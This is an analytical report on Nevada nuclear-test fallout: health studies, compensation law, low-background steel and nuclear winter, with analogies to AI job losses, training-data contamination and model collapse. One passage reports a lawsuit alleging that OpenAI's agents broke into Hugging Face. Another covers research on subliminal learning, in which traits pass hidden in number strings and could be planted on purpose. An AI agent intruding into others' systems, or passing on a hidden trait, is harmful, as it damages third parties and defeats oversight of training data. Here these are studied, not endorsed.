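Three years later the Public Health Service planned to examine about 2,000 schoolchildren in the county around St. George. One of its staff, Edward Weiss, had drafted an article on leukaemia deaths in the area. Gordon Dunning, the AEC's acting director of operational safety, objected to both in an internal memo, *PHS Studies in Utah* (Dunning, 1965). He reported that trying to stop the service "might do more harm than good to the Commission". He suggested formally pointing out its errors instead, in the hope of "averting a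 potential fallout scare".

Some of Dunning's criticisms were reasonable. He thought that averaging over all the years of testing would hide the effect of 1953, and that a single county had too few children for a clear answer. He also supported examining the children's thyroids. But his main reason for supporting the exams was that the AEC had to answer public allegations, and he saw no such "public relations need" for the rest of the work.

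### The leukaemia study of 1979

In February 1979 Joseph Lyon and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Childhood leukemias associated with fallout from nuclear testing*. They compared children who grew up in Utah during the tests with children who grew up there before or after. Time's *A Fallout of Nuclear Fear* reported that in the counties along the fallout's path, leukaemia deaths among children up to 14 were 2.4 times as high in the exposed group. The researchers found no consistent pattern for other childhood cancers, and wrote that the increase could be due to fallout "or to some other unexplained factor".

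The finding's weak point was its baseline, because the leukaemia rate among unexposed children in those counties was, for unknown reasons, only about half the national rate. The increase therefore took the exposed children's rate only slightly above normal. Land, McKay and Machado (1984) looked at deaths from 1950 to 1978 and found no pattern in time or place that fitted fallout. They concluded that the earlier result reflected an unusually low rate in southern Utah between 1944 and 1949.

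A larger study in 1990, *Leukemia in Utah and radioactive fallout from the Nevada test site*, estimated each person's dose from where they had lived. It compared 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. The overall association between dose and leukaemia was weak and could have been due to chance, though some subgroups showed significant trends. A review by the National Academies notes that most organs received less than 50 milligray (5 rads) from all the tests combined, too little for a study of this population to detect an effect. The thyroid was the exception, receiving more than 500 milligray in some people.

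So the 1979 study was rather weak evidence that fallout caused leukaemia, but it did a lot to make people examine the tests more closely.

### The 1997 estimate

Congress passed a law in 1982 ordering the government to estimate how much iodine-131 Americans had received from the Nevada tests. The National Cancer Institute started work in 1983 and took 14 years.

The NCI estimated how much iodine each test had left in each of 3,094 counties, using rainfall records and sheets of sticky film that the AEC had put out around the country in the 1950s to catch fallout. It then worked out where cows had grazed, where their milk had gone and how much of it people of different ages drank. The average thyroid dose across 160 million people was about 2 rads. Children received an average of 6 to 14 rads, and 27 to 112 rads in the 24 counties with the highest doses. Some of the hot spots were as far away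 as New England, where rain had brought the fallout down.

The NCI released a summary on 1 August 1997 and the full report on 1 October. Wald reported the NCI's estimate that the fallout had probably caused 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers. A later calculation that accounted for more of the uncertainty gave a range of 11,300 to 212,000, with a central estimate of 49,000.

The NCI calculated the number of these cancers from the doses and from what other kinds of radiation do to children, rather than counting cases. Klausner reported that when it looked for the excess in cancer registries and death records, it found no obvious correlation with the areas of high exposure. The most direct evidence came from nearly 2,500 children in Utah, Nevada and Arizona, whom doctors examined in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. Thyroid tumours were more common at higher doses, but the trend was statistically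 significant only when benign tumours were included.

Ortmeyer and Makhijani complained that the true doses to children were 15 to 70 times what Congress had heard. Klausner called the results "remarkably consistent" with what scientists had published in the 1960s. Both were right, though a parent in an ordinary county would have learned little from either comparison. The critics compared the results with the national averages from 1959, while Klausner used later estimates that included the most exposed children.

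The danger of contaminated milk came up at an international conference 4 years after the first Nevada test. Knapp estimated the doses in St. George 12 years after the test, and the public got dose estimates for every county after 46. The NCI had finished much of its work several years before it published, but said it was waiting until the report was complete. Since thyroid cancer is highly treatable, it could at least have shared its findings with doctors in the worst-hit counties.

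The government had asked the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council to review the results and advise on what to do. Their panel rejected a national screening programme because it found no evidence that screening would improve survival (Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*). Nine in ten patients with radiation-linked thyroid cancer already lived more than 30 years after diagnosis.

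### One case in five

Suppose a town would have had 400 cases of some cancer without fallout, and fallout raises everyone's risk by a quarter. The town now has 500 cases. Fallout caused 100 of them, or one in five, but the tumours all look alike and nobody can say which 100 they are. In general, if an exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, it accounts for a fraction

(*R* − 1)/*R*

of the cases among the people exposed. With *R* = 1.25, this is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. (The formula counts only extra cases. If fallout also made some people ill earlier than they would have been anyway, it harmed more than one patient in five.)

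A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. If statistics are the only evidence, fallout must have caused more than half of the cases, which requires *R* to be more than 2. In the town, all 500 patients would lose, even though fallout caused 100 of their cancers. If *R* were 2.5, fallout would have caused 60 per cent of the cases and every patient would win, including the 40 per cent whose cancer had another cause.

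Thyroid cancer from the Nevada tests falls close to this line. Klausner testified that 100 rads of external radiation in childhood raises the risk seven- to eightfold. If risk is proportional to dose and iodine-131 is equally harmful, which was uncertain, about 15 rads doubles the risk. The average American child received slightly less than that. At 10 rads the fraction is about 39 per cent, and for an infant in St. George who received 120 rads it is nearly 90 per cent. But the NCI's doses could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so many people could fall on either side of the line.

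### Allen v. United States

Nearly 1,200 people sued the federal government over about 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on the tests. According to Judge Logan's appeal ruling, the court tried 24 of the claims first to find a common approach for the rest.

On 10 May 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins found for the plaintiffs in ten of the 24 cases (*Allen v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 1984). Ball (1985), in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs*, explains that such plaintiffs may be able to show only an indirect or indeterminate link between exposure and illness. Jenkins therefore asked them to show that they had lived near the test site at the time, had probably received more radiation from fallout than from nature, and had a type of illness that radiation causes. From this and statistics on the size of the risk, he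 could infer that fallout had been a substantial factor, without proof that it had caused their particular cancer. Christoffel and Swartzman (1986), in *Nuclear weapons testing fallout*, welcomed this use of statistics as an advance on approaches in which one side wins everything.

The government appealed and won in 1987. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve official discretion. The court held that the conduct of the tests was such a decision, so the government was immune, according to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*. The court decided the appeal on immunity and not on what had caused the cancers, a question on which the plaintiffs had already persuaded one judge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

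### Place, period and disease

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Its conditions resemble Jenkins's, but an official can check them from documents. Claimants need only show that they were in a listed place during a listed period and later had a listed disease, and they do not have to prove what caused it.

Under the current rules in the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, someone who spent a year in Utah between January 1951 and November 1962 and later developed a cancer such as thyroid, breast or lung cancer can claim $100,000. The rules also cover uranium workers, people who took part in the tests, and people who lived near certain sites contaminated by waste from the bomb programme, including the area around Coldwater Creek in St. Louis.

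The act expired in 2024, and the government stopped taking new claims. Congress renewed and widened it on 4 July 2025, making New Mexicans exposed to fallout eligible for the first time, 80 years after the Trinity test. To qualify, they must have spent a year in the state between September 1944 and November 1962. Claims are due by 31 December 2027. A House bill introduced in August 2026 would extend the programme by 15 years (Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026)).

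Claims have arrived much faster than officials can settle them. By late February 2026, the Justice Department had received 13,705 claims under the new rules, approved 1,900 and denied none (Justice Department, *Awards to Date 02/25/2026*, 2026). By 17 November, more than 67,000 people had filed claims and more than 14,000 had won awards worth over $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reported that nearly 50,000 claims were still pending in October.

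These rules are crude. Most people who qualify would probably have had cancer anyway. Even by the NCI's highest estimate, Trinity fallout caused less than 1% of cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945. Someone who drank contaminated milk as a child in Montana doesn't qualify, although the NCI found hot spots there.

But no rule could pick out the patients whose cancer was caused by fallout, because nobody knows who they are. Paying each patient in proportion to the probability that fallout was the cause would be fairer in theory, but it would require individual doses, which the NCI found at the outset it could not calculate. The Justice Department describes the money as partial restitution to people who faced an "increased risk of disease" for the sake of national security. That justifies the payments better than claiming that fallout caused every cancer the act covers, since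 everyone who lived there was exposed without being asked.

### Jobs that never existed

AI may already be causing a harm visible only in statistics, though the comparison with fallout is this report's own. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

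This is harder to attribute than thyroid cancer, because a cancer patient at least has a diagnosis. A graduate who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the employer preferred someone else, had less money or had given the work to an AI system. If the employer never advertised the job, nobody even applied. We also can't apply the one-in-five calculation, because we don't know how many people were exposed or how much AI raised their risk.

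The baseline is also a weak point in this estimate, as it was in the leukaemia study. If employers hired unusually many office workers before and just after the pandemic, some of the missing jobs reflect a return to normal hiring. A better test would compare occupations whose work AI can do with similar ones whose work it can't, within the same industries and years.

### Who would pay for harm from AI?

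Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for answers in the rules for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage. One idea is strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that a company was careless. Another is pooled compensation, in which many parties pay into a common fund.

Tran sorts risks by their complexity and how long they take to unfold. The easiest to handle have a clear victim and a measurable loss. For example, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a bribery scandal, and insurers have begun testing policies for chatbot errors. Slow and diffuse harms are the hardest to handle. Tran does not propose a particular scheme because countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one. He also asks whether public money should cover the risks of private companies at all.

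Strict liability would do little for people who were never hired, because they would still have to prove cause, even though they would no longer have to prove fault. Proving cause was also the harder problem for the people downwind of Nevada. A pooled fund could help if it had criteria like those of the 1990 act. It might use occupation, period and loss of earnings in place of the act's place, period and disease, and AI companies could pay for it through a levy. The fund would also pay some people who were out of work for other reasons. That was easier to accept for fallout, because the government had plainly exposed everyone in the listed places, whereas nobody has yet shown that AI caused the missing jobs.

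Lawmakers have so far focused on a different kind of harm. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, but probably not an employer that buys an AI system, uses it as intended and hires fewer people.

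California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, also concerns a harm whose source is known. Investigators have established that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the court can concentrate on what OpenAI should have foreseen and done. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI can't use the defence that defeated the Utah plaintiffs, because the exemption for official discretion protects the federal government and not private companies. A person harmed by a federal agency's decision to use AI might well face that defence.

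### The tracer

Fallout is a physical substance that scientists can trace to its source, which gave the people exposed to it one advantage over people who may be losing out to AI. Iodine-131 in fresh milk was a sign of recent fission, since it decays too fast to be left over from older fission. Knapp called it "a most sensitive indication" of new fission products.

Fallout records remain useful long after the iodine-131 has decayed. Philippe and colleagues reconstructed the fallout from each of 93 Nevada tests using its recorded date, place and yield. Their first results for bombs that exploded high in the air were too low by a factor of ten or more. After they changed the assumed particle sizes, 64 per cent of their county estimates were within a factor of two of the NCI's. They chose the new sizes to fit the NCI's estimates, so the agreement is not an independent check. They could make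 the adjustment only because the AEC had collected fallout on sticky film in the 1950s.

A tracer shows who was exposed and to what, but not who fell ill because of it. For AI and jobs, even the record of exposure is missing. Employers could supply part of it by recording when they give a task to an AI system and how many people they had planned to hire for it. Researchers could then compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and estimate how many jobs were lost in each occupation, though, as with the NCI's counties, they could not identify the people affected.

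## Low-background steel and AI-generated text

People who built sensitive radiation detectors wanted to keep fallout out of the metal, because even a trace of radioactivity there could hide the signal they were looking for. Some of them used steel made before 1945. Since late 2022, writers have used this "low-background steel" as a metaphor for text written before ChatGPT, which they fear is the last text uncontaminated by AI models. But measurements of steel from the fallout years support the popular story of contaminated steel less strongly than the metaphor implies.

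### Rooms made from a battleship

Technicians measure how much radioactive material someone has absorbed by placing the person beside a gamma-ray detector for several minutes. The signal is faint, so a thick shield must block radiation from the ground, the air and space, and the shield itself must give off very little.

In 1964 the US Navy cut six armour plates from a gun turret of the USS Indiana, a battleship that had fought in the Pacific. Moeller recounts in *The Battleship in Building One* that the 65 tons of metal went into a radiation-counting room at a veterans' hospital near Chicago. The hospital said in a press release that fallout was a chief reason for using pre-1945 armour. When the counter was last used, in the 1990s, it detected radium in a patient's old wristwatch.

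Another 210 tons of the ship's hull became a room with walls 30 centimetres thick, first in Utah and then at Richland, Washington. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) reports that the room cuts background radiation about fiftyfold over much of the relevant range. Its users have measured radioactivity in the bodies of thousands of nuclear workers and of children from Chernobyl. Marshall Islanders exposed to Bravo's fallout were tested in a similar "iron room" at Argonne National Laboratory, according to a column in Connect Savannah.

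The column also gives the usual explanation for using old metal. Smelting blows large amounts of air into a furnace, and in the years of atmospheric testing that air carried radioactive dust, mainly cobalt-60, which forms when ordinary cobalt absorbs a neutron. Cobalt-60 is a particular problem in steel because cobalt bonds with iron and stays in the melt, whereas caesium-137 leaves in the dust and radium in the slag. Steelmakers could produce small clean batches by limiting the air, but this was expensive compared with using scrapped warships.

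### How much of the contamination was fallout?

In the late 1950s the US National Bureau of Standards began a programme to measure how much fallout was contaminating the metals used in detectors. *Low-Level Radioactivity Measurements on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*, by Rodriguez-Pasqués, Steinberg and colleagues, reported the results in 1972. The team had measured about 200 steel samples, many cut from railway rails, which are easy to date because the maker stamps the year on each one. Ten samples came from Argentina, where fallout had been five to ten times lighter than in the Northern Hemisphere.

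The steel's yearly average radioactivity did not jump dramatically during the fallout period, and the Argentine samples were similar to the others. If large amounts of fallout had been getting into the steel, radioactivity should have risen in the testing years, and the Argentine steel should have been cleaner. Rodriguez-Pasqués and colleagues concluded that the contamination was probably natural, from the decay products of uranium and thorium. Two pieces of aluminium were possible exceptions.

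The steel may still have contained some fallout. The Bureau found natural contamination of around 0.02 picocuries per gram, or 740 millibecquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one decay per second). Physicists searching for dark matter now worry about steel with a fiftieth of that. Fallout too slight for the Bureau to detect could still have spoiled a more delicate experiment, though it would have added little to the natural contamination.

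Steelmakers also contaminated their own product. Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013) describes how they put cobalt-60 pellets in the brick linings of blast furnaces, under licence from the AEC. As the brick wore away, the pellets dropped into the molten iron, and operators could tell from the falling radiation reading that the lining was getting thin. Recycling then spread the cobalt through much of the world's steel.

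Radioactive contamination in steel now comes mainly from scrap, usually because a lost or abandoned medical or industrial radiation source ends up in a furnace. In 1983, a source melted at Auburn Steel in New York left more than 100 tons of steel with about 420,000 picocuries of cobalt-60 per gram. Two plates that had picked up cobalt-60 from fallout by 1960 had an estimated 0.05 picocuries per gram, about eight million times less. The fallout cobalt-60 was on the surface, where blasting or polishing could remove it.

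The fallout that got into the air has mostly gone. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, so what was in the air in 1963, the year of the test ban, had decayed to about a two-thousandth by 2021, and much less had arrived to replace it. Sandia National Laboratories no longer considers fallout a significant source of contamination in steel. Many steelworks had also switched from blowing air through the metal to blowing pure oxygen, which kept out most of the fallout that remained in the air.

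Detector builders can now order clean steel. The Daya Bay neutrino experiment in China had 260 tons made in one batch, with less than a fifteenth of the cobalt-60 its design allowed (*The Detector System of The Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (2015)). For PandaX-II, a search for dark matter, a Chinese steelmaker supplied plates made from iron ore instead of scrap (*Low Background Stainless Steel for the Pressure Vessel* (2016)). Physicists mostly attribute the cobalt-60 they still find to the steel industry. *The veto system of the DarkSide-50 experiment* (2015) reports 13 millibecquerels per kilogram in one vessel, or one decay every 76 seconds in each kilogram, and attributes the cobalt-60 to careless disposal of cobalt sources and to cobalt added during production.

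### From steel to text

On 5 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald likened the steel needed for sensitive detectors to the pre-2022 data that future AI would need. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who later joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website listing sources of text from before AI generation became widespread. Several essays made the same comparison that spring and summer, and in July Scientific American reported that some insiders expected what had happened with steel to happen with training data. The wider press took up the comparison in June 2025, when Graham-Cumming wrote about the site.

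*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (Pant, 2025) traces much of this history. Pant, a former technology chief at The New York Times, argues that an archive from before AI could become a media company's most valuable asset. Pant was also advising a company that connects publishers with AI developers, and so had a reason to hope that old articles would become valuable. But the essay acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison, including that ChatGPT's release doesn't cleanly separate human writing from AI writing. The Associated Press was already publishing automated earnings reports in 2015, so an article from before ChatGPT isn't certain to be human work, and plenty of people have written without AI since.

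The metaphor combines two separate claims. One is that machine-written text is mixing into the written record in a way that is hard to undo. The other is that AI models trained on the mixture will get worse.

### How rare things disappear

The second claim rests on research into model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The rare parts of the original data, which *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calls the "tail", disappear first.

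A simplified example shows why. Suppose an idiom occurs on average once in 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the idiom is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the successor learns only from those sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the idiom. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can pass it on. An expression ten times as common has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the same generation. Each further generation can lose more rare expressions in the same way.

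In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on text from Wikipedia, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and so on. In one version they trained each new model only on generated text, and in another they kept 10 per cent of the original text. Pant notes that the models got worse in both versions.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, questioned the set-up. Shumailov's experiments mostly replaced the old data with each new batch, but people do not delete the old internet whenever a new model comes out. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each batch of generated text to everything that had come before, the models did not collapse. This held for models of several sizes and designs. (Their original data were children's stories that an AI had written, so what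 protected the models was keeping the first dataset, whoever or whatever had produced it.)

They explained the difference with a chain of simple linear models, each fitted to data from the one before. Say that fitting a model to one batch of data adds a random error with a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after *n* generations the variance is *n*. If the batches accumulate and are all the same size, the newest one makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its error shifts the result by only 1/*n* as much. Variance depends on the square of the shift, which makes the total

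1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

After ten generations this comes to 1.55, compared with 10 under replacement. However long the chain becomes, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Real training falls between these cases. Old text stays available, as in the second experiment, but AI can produce new text much faster than people can, so the batches are not the same size. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic design, in which each new model gets a fresh batch of authentic data together with machine-made versions of the older batches. In tests on the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, a modified training objective reduced the damage. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) proposes using collapse to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. The model regenerates the text repeatedly, since memorised passages may hold steady while others drift.

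There is little sign that the models people use have become less capable. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is hard to reconcile with general collapse. But METR was looking at well-specified tasks, and collapse removes unusual material first. A model could get better at programming every month while the range of expressions in its prose shrank, and a programming test would not reveal that. To find out, researchers would have to compare the variety of models' writing over time with a sample of human writing from before the models existed. The need for such a sample seems a better reason to keep old text than the fear that AI development will stop without it.

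### Counting machine-written text

The first claim, that AI text is mixing into the record, is plainly true. Many misinformation sites published a rapidly growing number of machine-written articles in 2022 and 2023. It is much harder to estimate how much of the web was written by AI.

Cobalt-60 always emits gamma rays at the same two energies, 1.17 and 1.33 MeV, so a physicist can identify it in a piece of metal of unknown history. AI text has no such signature. Its patterns change with each new model, and anyone can alter them by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a chosen kind of text. When 250 people tried to identify text from fine-tuned models, they were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Off-the-shelf detection software also performed particularly poorly on this text.

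These errors feed into any estimate of the total. If a detector catches a fraction *d* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, and it flags a fraction *m* of all pages, then the true share of AI pages is

(*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags half the pages on the web as AI-generated. If it catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text, the true share is 0.45/0.85, or 53 per cent. If it catches only 60 per cent because newer models are harder to detect, the true share is 82 per cent. A survey that used the same detector every year could therefore show the share levelling off while it was still rising. Researchers can correct for this only if they keep testing the detector on text whose origin they know, including text from the latest models.

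The formula also assumes that every page is either human-written or AI-generated, but a reporter may write an article, have an AI system shorten it and then correct the result. The number of decays per second fully measures how contaminated steel is. As Pant points out, "contaminated" text could mean text with factual errors, sameness, missing sources or undisclosed help, and a reader cannot tell which of these is present just from knowing that AI was used.

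### A trait hidden in strings of numbers

Someone who compares enough text can see model collapse and clumsy AI prose. The closest match to fallout's invisibility is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and investigates when it works.

The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation. They then train a "student" model on thousands of the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is sometimes much more likely to name the cat. A reader could find no mention of cats in the training data, and a filter for objectionable words would remove nothing.

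The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it generates, so a student trained to reproduce those digits can acquire the preference too. Earlier work traced the signal to the places in the lists where the teacher and an untrained student would predict different digits. When researchers left those places out of the training, the trait no longer transferred.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile and depends on a common training shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves these grids unchanged and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin grids whose width is called the rank. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. In their tests, traits passed on best at intermediate ranks and hardly at all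 at very low or very high ones. When they retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, a version of the open model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to 50.4 per cent when each conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without that instruction, it was 12.9 per cent. Switching off the correction only where the model was processing the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

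These results make accidental contamination from ordinary web pages look unlikely, at least by this route. The student in these experiments trained only on one teacher's output, while a model that learns from the web sees text from millions of people and many AI systems. But the paper's title claims somewhat more than the experiments can show. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA is responsible there too.

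The greater risk is probably inside AI companies, where developers often train one model on another's output. If the older model has an unnoticed fault, careful reading of its output might not stop the fault from passing to the newer one. Nief and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could plant a trait on purpose. Fallout in milk was invisible too, but a laboratory could detect the iodine without knowing which bomb it came from. Finding the signal in the numbers, however, required a comparison with the teacher's own predictions, and a buyer of training data may have no access to the teacher.

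### Filters, dates and copies

The analogy with steel understates the problem of AI-generated text. Most of the fallout contamination in new steel went away on its own as the radioactive material decayed after atmospheric nuclear tests ended. AI-generated text does not decay, and no treaty bans producing more of it.

In other ways, text is easier to deal with than steel. A steelmaker can't pick cobalt atoms out of a melt, but a developer can sort documents one by one, and doesn't need to know who wrote them if there is some way to tell good ones from bad. If a model solves 20 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, training its successor on all its answers would mean training on mostly wrong ones. But if a checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 83 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The checker adds information that the first model did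 not have, which is why selected synthetic data can improve a model while unselected synthetic data degrade it.

This works well for mathematics and computer programs, which a machine can check. It works less well for essays or news. A strict filter can also discard unusual writing, and losing that writing is the first symptom of collapse. Nor would a filter catch a trait hidden in number strings, since nothing is wrong with the numbers themselves.

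Dates help researchers when filters don't work. The Bureau of Standards could test the story about steel because the rails had years stamped on them, and an archive with reliable dates would let researchers run the same kind of test on language. The dates must show when the text was written. Pant gives the example of an archive exported in 2025 that contains a 2019 report and its correction, where the export date doesn't show when either was written. For new work, people can document the origin instead of trying to detect it afterwards. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as human-written based on a signed agreement with the author. The certification depends on the author's honesty, but new models don't make it less accurate.

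Old text also goes out of date, whereas the Indiana's armour shields a detector as well today as it would have in 1941. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would lack information about the years since, so an AI developer can't rely on that text alone indefinitely. But any number of people can use copies of an archive if its owner allows it, unlike a battleship, which can only be cut up once.

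The hospital near Chicago was probably guarding against less fallout than it supposed. Its choice was still reasonable, because the Navy had plenty of scrap and the armour would have made a good shield in any case. Keeping dated copies of human writing is reasonable for similar reasons. It costs little, historians and linguists will want the material even if models never collapse, and deleted text can't be collected later.

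## Nuclear winter: an effect recognised decades late

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned of fallout in 1940, before anyone had built a bomb. No one pointed out what smoke from burning cities might do until 1982, although smoke could well be deadlier. Brian Toon, one of the atmospheric scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter, gives rough figures in the abstract of a lecture at Stanford University, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Failed harvests and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times as many as the explosions.

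### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash from a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a column of smoke high into the air.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that the effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, smoke can stay for years, as delayed fallout did. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the smoke keeps rising. The ground below becomes dark, cold and dry, and crops fail in countries that had no part in the war.

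Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, review the calculations. About a third of the American and Soviet arsenals of the early 1980s would have produced some 150 million tonnes of smoke. Spread evenly over the Earth, that is only 0.3 grams per square metre, but in their models it keeps much of the Northern Hemisphere below freezing in summer. They also modelled a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs produce 5 million tonnes. The world cools by more than 1°C, and the fraction of the smoke left after *t* years is

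e^(−*t*/7),

so about a quarter remains after ten years.

Each additional layer of smoke blocks less sunlight than the one before. If one layer lets through 20 per cent of the sunlight, a second lets through 20 per cent of that, or 4 per cent. Doubling the smoke therefore increases the share of light blocked from 80 to 96 per cent, so halving a very large arsenal might reduce the effect on the climate by less than half.

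### Why it took until 1982

The United States had thousands of warheads by the mid-1950s, and Hiroshima had already shown that a nuclear bomb could start a firestorm. A 1975 study looked at the environmental effects of nuclear war. But analysts estimating the casualties of such a war mostly counted deaths from blast, burns and radiation, and the knowledge needed to estimate other effects was scattered across several fields.

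In a 1982 paper, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war could set off huge forest fires and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke, but they didn't say whether the smoke would cool the ground or warm it. In a series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Birks traces the theory of nuclear winter to work on supersonic airliners, the ozone layer and wildfire smoke.

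The next year Toon, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and two colleagues realised that cities and industrial areas would produce even more smoke than forests, and that the soot would rise into the stratosphere. They named the result "nuclear winter". According to Space Daily's *Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the 1983 'TTAPS' paper* (2026), they first ran the calculations on a model built to study dust storms on Mars.

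Weapons designers and their critics had all missed this danger, which makes nuclear winter a much better example than fallout is of a technology with an effect that its makers did not foresee. Officials hid the readings from Trinity, but nobody seems to have hidden the danger of nuclear winter. It also had no latency period, since the cooling would begin within weeks of a war.

### Milder estimates and the height of the smoke

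The 1983 model covered a single column of air in the middle of a continent, with no ocean to supply warmth, so it was likely to exaggerate the cooling. The same year, two Soviet scientists, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, used a three-dimensional model that included an ocean. Their model was extremely coarse, with grid squares more than 1,300 kilometres from north to south and two atmospheric layers, but it still produced freezing temperatures over land.

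In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reappraised the theory in *Foreign Affairs* and expected a milder and shorter cooling, later called "nuclear autumn". Estimates then became more severe again. Models from 2007 onwards covered the whole stratosphere and simulated a decade instead of weeks, and the heated smoke in them stayed up for years. Robock and colleagues report that several other climate models gave very similar results for the simulated war between India and Pakistan. They are defending their own theory, but most of the remaining disagreement is about two inputs to the climate models, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. In some simulations most of the soot stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain could wash it out.

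Nobody has observed a nuclear winter. The only known nuclear firestorm was at Hiroshima, and scientists still disagree about it. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues estimated the height of the firestorm's smoke. The navigator of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was at least 750 kilometres away and about 7.4 kilometres up. A military memorandum recorded that the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze, not the curvature of the Earth, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

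If light travelled in straight lines, the horizon from a height *h* would be about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For the aircraft, this distance would be 308 kilometres. The cloud was 442 kilometres beyond that, so its top would have had to be at least 442²/(2*R*), or about 15 kilometres, above the ground to be visible. But air bends light downwards, which lets people see slightly past this horizon. After allowing for this and for errors in the aircraft's position, Romps and his colleagues were 95 per cent confident that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

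That is evidence against the idea that firestorm smoke stays low. But they describe this height as the upper troposphere, whereas Robock and colleagues state that Hiroshima's smoke entered the stratosphere. The new result is compatible with smoke reaching the stratosphere but doesn't show that it did. It also depends heavily on one sentence in a memorandum, and it can't be used to work out how much soot there was.

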